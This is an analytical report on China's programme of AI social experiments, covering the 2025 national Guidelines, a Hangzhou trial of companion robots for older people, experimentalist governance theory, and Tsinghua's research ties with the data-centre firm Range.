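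People in the programme know how to judge this kind of work. The Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base published a review of a South Korean experiment with flipped classrooms, in which pupils watch the lesson at home and use class time for discussion. The reviewer, Chen Xiaoyu, doubted the result because the experiment had no control group and the researchers used only descriptive statistics. She also noted that a television crew had followed the whole experiment, which could have changed how people behaved. The first two objections also apply to Li's reading homework.

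The Chinese speakers at the 2025 forum mostly described successes and general risks. Ahmed Elsabbagh of Ain Shams University in Cairo gave the clearest account of trouble in a speaker's own institution. According to Digital Watch, he said that students were using AI to cheat and that academics' use of it to write proposals was also causing problems. Local governments that are expected to produce governance models have less reason to be so frank. The ten cases presented at the forum also have a commercial connection, because Su's co-author, Zhou Chaolan, represents Range Group, which runs data centres for the AI industry.

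Even honest success stories can mislead if nobody publishes the failures. Suppose none of the 2,000 application scenarios had any real effect, and researchers tested each one once at the usual 5 per cent significance level. About 100 would show a significant effect by chance, and about 50 of these would look like improvements, more than enough to fill a book of ten cases. To rule this out, the programme could publish a register of all 2,000 scenarios, listing the planned measure and comparison for each before work begins and adding the result afterwards, good or bad.

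## From local experiments to national guidelines, 2025 and 2026

The eight government bodies that invited applications in 2021 did not ask for a comparison group. The government first recommended comparison groups to the bases in *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）* (2025), its guidelines on standardisation for the development and governance of an intelligent society. The CAC's secretariat and the general office of the State Administration for Market Regulation, the agency responsible for national standards, released these 2025 Guidelines on 10 June.

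The two offices advise researchers to divide participants into experimental and control groups, choose a sound sampling method, turn vague effects into measurable variables and obtain any necessary ethics review. They do not explicitly ask for measurements before the technology arrives, and do not ask anyone to publish the results.

### Three levels of impact

The Guidelines sort AI's effects into three levels, which SESEC's *China Guidelines for Building Smart Society and Governance Framework* translates as micro, meso and macro.

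| Level | Example | Possible effect | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals (micro) | Facial recognition | People feel more or less secure | Answers to surveys on risk and security |
| Organisations (meso) | AI in manufacturing | Firms reorganise how they manage work | Production efficiency and quality |
| Society (macro) | AI in emergency management | Governments handle risks better or worse | Speed of response and of moving resources |

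The Guidelines' examples of things to measure include neither jobs nor wages, although Su and Huang raised a fear about employment in 2019. The Guidelines do mention employment as something self-driving cars could affect, and structural unemployment as a subject for future standards.

### Companion robots and the three phases

The Guidelines divide an AI social experiment into organised implementation, scientific measurement and comprehensive feedback. Su and Zhou Chaonan, chair of the data-centre company Range, lead a trial of companion robots for older people, which goes through similar steps. *陪伴之外，智能体将改变什么* (Zhang Ming and Chen Zhuoyu, 2026), an article in the newspaper *Zhejiang Daily*, describes the trial but does not connect it with an experiment base.

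In the first phase, the partners choose a technology and a setting, agree on who does what, and plan for ethical risks. The robot trial began in Beijing in 2025 with retired university teachers and older villagers. Su and Zhou plan to supply robots to 300 to 500 households across the country and follow the households for three years. In August 2026, thirty households in Hangzhou each received two robots: Yuanluobo, which plays Chinese chess with a mechanical arm, and Yuanbao, which chats and tells stories.

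Community workers in one Hangzhou neighbourhood went door to door, looking first for people who lived alone or whose children had moved out, and asked whether they were willing to take part. Residents signed consent forms and can withdraw at any time. The robots do not record video or faces, or keep full conversations. These are good protections, but people who agree to live with a robot probably differ from neighbours who refuse, so a fair comparison group would also have to be made up of people willing to take part.

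The second phase is measurement. Su wants to know whether the robots improve older people's mood and quality of life, and whether they change relations with family and neighbours. To find out, the team needs measures such as a loneliness score or the number of neighbours a person talks to each week. The robots mainly record how often people use them. A man who plays chess with one every evening may be happier, or he may have stopped playing with his neighbours.

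Zhang and Chen report that the team will use the data for comparisons, but they don't mention any households without robots. The team could recruit twice as many willing households as it has robots, assign the robots by lottery, and ask the remaining households to wait a year. Researchers would have to visit both groups equally often, because a friendly visitor may relieve loneliness even without a robot.

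Group size also limits what a trial can detect. With *n* households in each group, a simple trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 30 households in each group, that effect is about 0.72 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above roughly three quarters of the comparison group. With 250 in each group, it is about 0.25, enough to lift the same person above about 60 per cent. Thirty homes in Hangzhou can therefore reveal practical problems, but they are too few to detect a modest change in loneliness.

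After two months, most households kept the robots in the living room, and most residents thought of them more as companions than as appliances. Some found Yuanbao too quiet. It also misunderstood strong local accents, and residents it repeatedly misunderstood used it less. The team will pass these comments to the manufacturers as part of the third phase, feedback.

Under the Guidelines, researchers should also turn their findings into technical standards and policy advice, and evaluate the experiment itself. The evaluation covers the site, the organisation, ethics, progress against the plan and the use of the results. It does not cover the strength of the evidence, so a well-organised trial with no control group could still get a good evaluation.

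### Advice, and standards still to be written

The rest of the document is a plan for a system of standards in five parts:

- General standards set common terms, classifications and codes.
- Standards of principle cover human well-being, ethics and safety.
- Application standards cover nine fields: grassroots governance, health, energy, the environment, education, elderly care, sport, the economy and the justice system.
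- Technical and method standards cover the measurement of social effects, experimental design, simulation, ethics review and the handling of data.
- Evaluation standards cover overall impact, how well the organisations using AI perform, and risks that arise during experiments.

A standard for simulations could be valuable in Wuhan if it required developers to test their forecasts against what later happened. But the Guidelines only list the subjects such a standard should cover.

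Little in the document is binding. Local governments, companies and research bodies "may consult" it. People running experiments "must" follow a list of principles, which include providing a simple way to stop using an AI service and an alternative for those who find the technology difficult. Such an alternative would help the older resident who used to telephone the complaints office, but the document sets no penalty and names no inspector. Digital Policy Alert's *standardisation guidelines for development and governance of intelligent society* classifies the policy as a "testing requirement", which overstates its force. The CAC could make compliance a condition of remaining a base, but the text does not do so.

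The document does not list its drafters. Two weeks after its release, Guo Yong, vice-chair of Tsinghua's university council, told the UN forum that the two government offices had organised the work. He also mentioned research by Tsinghua and the China National Institute of Standardization, a state research body, but it is unclear from Digital Watch's machine transcript whether he meant past or future research.

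The wording of the Guidelines is better evidence of Tsinghua's influence. Their three phases, and their advice to turn broad effects into measurable variables, closely follow the 2020 article by Su, Wei and Huang. No comparable evidence shows what the standardisation institute itself contributed.

The bases' influence is harder to find. The Guidelines describe standards as an important outcome of AI social experiments, yet they cite no base, experiment or result. Three of the nine fields (energy, the economy and justice) have no specialised bases, while city management, which has ten, has no heading of its own. The bases may have informally influenced the drafting, but no standard can be traced to a base's findings. Such a link would be easy to check if, for example, a future standard for elderly-care robots set a minimum volume and cited the Hangzhou visits.

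### Experimentalist governance

The Institute's scholars have a theory of why rules should come from experiments, which they call "experimentalist governance". They took it to the UN forum two years before the Guidelines came out. *Intelligent Society Governance Based on Experimentalism* (IGF, 2023) called for an "experimental and iterative" model. In *迈向智能社会*, Su and Wei (2025) present AI social experiments as the leading example of the theory.

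*智能社会研究* predicts that command and control, in which a government sets a rule in advance and officials enforce it, will fail for several reasons. Hierarchies depend partly on senior officials knowing things that others do not, and data networks weaken that advantage. A company with a key algorithm may have more influence than an office that formally ranks above it. AI systems may also gain enough autonomy to make it unclear who is responsible for what they do. And because the technology changes fast, rules that extend old habits of thought may not fit the problems that arise.

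The authors therefore expect workable rules to come from ordinary people and local organisations, who act, review the results and adjust. They trace the idea to John Dewey, the American philosopher who judged ideas by their practical results. In District A, staff might discover that older residents had stopped making complaints after the AI system replaced the telephone line. They could bring the line back, and other districts could copy them. An official writing a national rule in advance might not have foreseen the problem.

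This is a good argument for trying things locally, but the paper goes further and calls its approach the only feasible one. A district that can restore its own telephone line still cannot change the algorithm of a video app with hundreds of millions of users across the country. Central orders sometimes work too, and the national clean-up of educational apps may be an example. The base programme also depends on central authority.

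Xu Lei (2026), in *实验主义治理*, supports the approach but gives more attention to how it can go wrong. Xu, who studies the ethics of technology at Nanjing Agricultural University, draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's definition of experimentalist governance. In their definition, a central body sets broad goals and measures, local bodies find their own ways to meet them, everyone compares results, and the central body revises the goals. The comparison depends on shared measures, which the 2021 call did not provide.

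Xu worries that companies will hide risks or select favourable data, and that experimenters will rush the explanations they owe to participants. Trials may also concentrate on leading companies and miss the needs of smaller ones, and an AI system may change before anyone can use the findings. He proposes four safeguards:

- **Risk management.** Experts grade the risks beforehand, dangerous applications start small, and the organisers stop a trial if serious harm appears.
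- **Information.** Companies register and publish their plans before they start, then report regularly on progress and risks.
- **Rights.** Participants give informed consent, can leave without a reason, and have access to complaints procedures, mediation and courts.
- **Liability.** Companies get limited protection from legal responsibility if they register the risks, follow the safety plan and report openly.

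The Hangzhou trial already has some of these, including consent and the right to leave. The newspaper account does not mention a public plan, an outside assessor or anyone responsible for compensation. The Guidelines call for clear responsibility and a way to hold people to account after an accident, but they do not specify who would pay if, for example, Yuanbao gave a resident bad advice about medicine and she ended up in hospital.

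Xu's rule on liability is more detailed. In technical tests, a company that followed its registered plan would not be liable for unexpected faults. Once a product is in wider use, the protection would cover only minor harm from the technology's inherent limits, and never deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. It would probably not apply to the hospital case. Where it did apply, the injured person could be left with the cost. Xu does not explain who would compensate them, but insurance paid for by the organisers could do so.

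Xu's safeguards protect participants better than they protect the quality of the evidence. One of his success stories is an AI system in Hangzhou's Yuhang district that has handled more than 370,000 local incidents since 2024 and cut the average handling time by over 30 per cent. Yuhang is close to a real District A, but Xu gives no figures for a similar district over the same period, so there is no District B to compare it with.

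### The ten cases, information cocoons and simulated societies

At the UN forum in June 2025, the Institute presented *The Chinese Story of Intelligent Society Development and Governance*, a book of ten cases by Su and Zhou. The organisers had advertised a different publication, a research report with an index for assessing the social effects of generative AI, according to IGF's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025). The official account of the session covers the ten cases but does not mention the index, which would have been more useful for comparing bases.

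Su said that Springer would publish the book in 2026, but it is unclear whether it has. Guangming Online's *第五届智能社会发展与治理论坛举办 聚焦人工智能社会治理* (2026), a report on the Institute's October forum, lists *智能社会研究* and a textbook among the Institute's achievements, but not the Springer edition.

Su is also an author of two larger research projects, both led by engineers. One concerns "information cocoons", in which recommendation algorithms and users' own choices gradually narrow what people see. The researchers studied the behaviour of 570 million users of news and video services, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*. They measured variety with information entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of a person's viewing that goes to each topic. If someone divides her viewing equally among four topics, its entropy is 2 bits.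 If one topic grows to 85 per cent and the others shrink to 5 per cent each, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits.

After a year, entropy had fallen for more than 57 per cent of active users. If people's viewing drifted at random, entropy would fall for about half of them, so the size of the falls matters as much as the number of people affected. The researchers also built a model of the feedback between users and algorithms, which predicts abrupt shifts from varied viewing to partial and then deep cocoons.

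The other project, *AgentSociety* (2026) by Piao, Yan and colleagues, uses language models to simulate more than 10,000 people and records five million interactions. The team used it to study polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income, hurricanes and urban sustainability. Unlike the published description of Wuhan's simulator, *AgentSociety* compares the simulated results with those of real experiments, and it reports that they agree. This is encouraging, but the language models may have learned the results of well-known experiments from their training data. Predicting the results of an experiment that nobody has yet run would be a stronger test.

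Both lead authors and most of their co-authors work in Tsinghua's Department of Electronic Engineering. Su and Zhang Fang, who manages the robot trial, are the only authors from the School of Public Policy and Management, which houses the Institute. Neither paper lists the Institute among its affiliations, so the Institute can claim a share in this work through Su, but not credit for leading it.

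### The partnership with Range

In 2023 Range and Tsinghua founded the Tsinghua-Range Joint Research Institute for Intelligent Society, with Zhou as director. At the 2025 forum, she announced that Range also planned a fund at Tsinghua for teachers and students who work on governing the intelligent society. (The forum transcript misspells her name as Zhou Chaolan.)

Besides giving money, Range takes part in the work. Its chair wrote the book of cases with Su and leads the robot trial with him, and a Hangzhou institute that carries Range's name runs the trial there. The joint institute also co-hosted the October 2026 forum. Range stands to gain if people welcome AI companions into their homes, because demand for computing power would probably grow.

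The Institute's own goals are also in tension. Tsinghua University describes an "Institute for Intelligent Society" under Su, apparently the same body, whose aims include both assessing AI's social effects and speeding up the development of general AI.

There is no evidence that Range has changed or suppressed a finding. The greater risk is probably that its funding influences which questions researchers choose and which results they emphasise. For instance, Su counts AI's energy use, much of which comes from data centres, among the ten main problems of an intelligent society. The forum accounts do not disclose how much Range pays or whether it can review findings before publication. The robot team could reduce the concern by publishing its measures now and having researchers with no link to Range analyse the results.

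### The programme in late 2026

The central government still supports AI social experiments. Xu notes that the State Council called for more work on them in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). At the forum on 17 October 2026, representatives of more than 30 institutions launched a shared online teaching programme on governing the intelligent society, under the Ministry of Education. Wang Qinmin, who heads the national expert committee on e-government, called for better monitoring and evaluation.

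Guangming Online does not report a second batch of bases, new standards or any change in the programme's status. It also does not report whether the original 92 bases met the goals that the eight government bodies had set for 2025.
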